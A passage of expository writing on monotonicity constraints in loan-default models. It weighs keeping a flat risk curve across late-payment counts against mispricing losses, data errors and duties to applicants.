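Even if the lender has ten thousand borrowers in each group and the dip between two and three late payments is clearly real, the lender may want to keep the curve flat. If the dip comes from the lender's own easier terms after a third late payment, it will disappear when those terms end. If the constraint is a rule about how to treat people, of the kind Wang and Gupta defend, a default rate can't refute it. The loss of accuracy is also often small, as it was in most of the clinical and fairness experiments.

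The first objection to the flat curve is its effect on borrowers. It rates both groups at 13 per cent, which overestimates the risk of borrowers with three late payments by one percentage point and underestimates the risk of those with two by the same amount. If each loan is £10,000 and a default loses all of it, a lender who prices loans at their expected loss would overcharge the first group and undercharge the second by £1 million each. A competitor with a more accurate model could then win over the overcharged borrowers and leave the lender with the underpriced loans.

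A clear contradiction can also signal a mistake in the data, like the negative equity ratios or the code of −7 for borrowers who have never paid late. Enforcing the constraint would hide the mistake, whereas correcting the input might remove the contradiction.

A lender that imposed the constraint only because it believed risk behaves that way can drop the constraint over the range where data are plentiful and keep it elsewhere. If the lender instead imposed it as a duty to applicants, the lender can keep it everywhere, but should measure how much accuracy is lost and which borrowers that harms. The lender can still use the unconstrained model for work that doesn't affect individual applicants, such as estimating next year's total losses.
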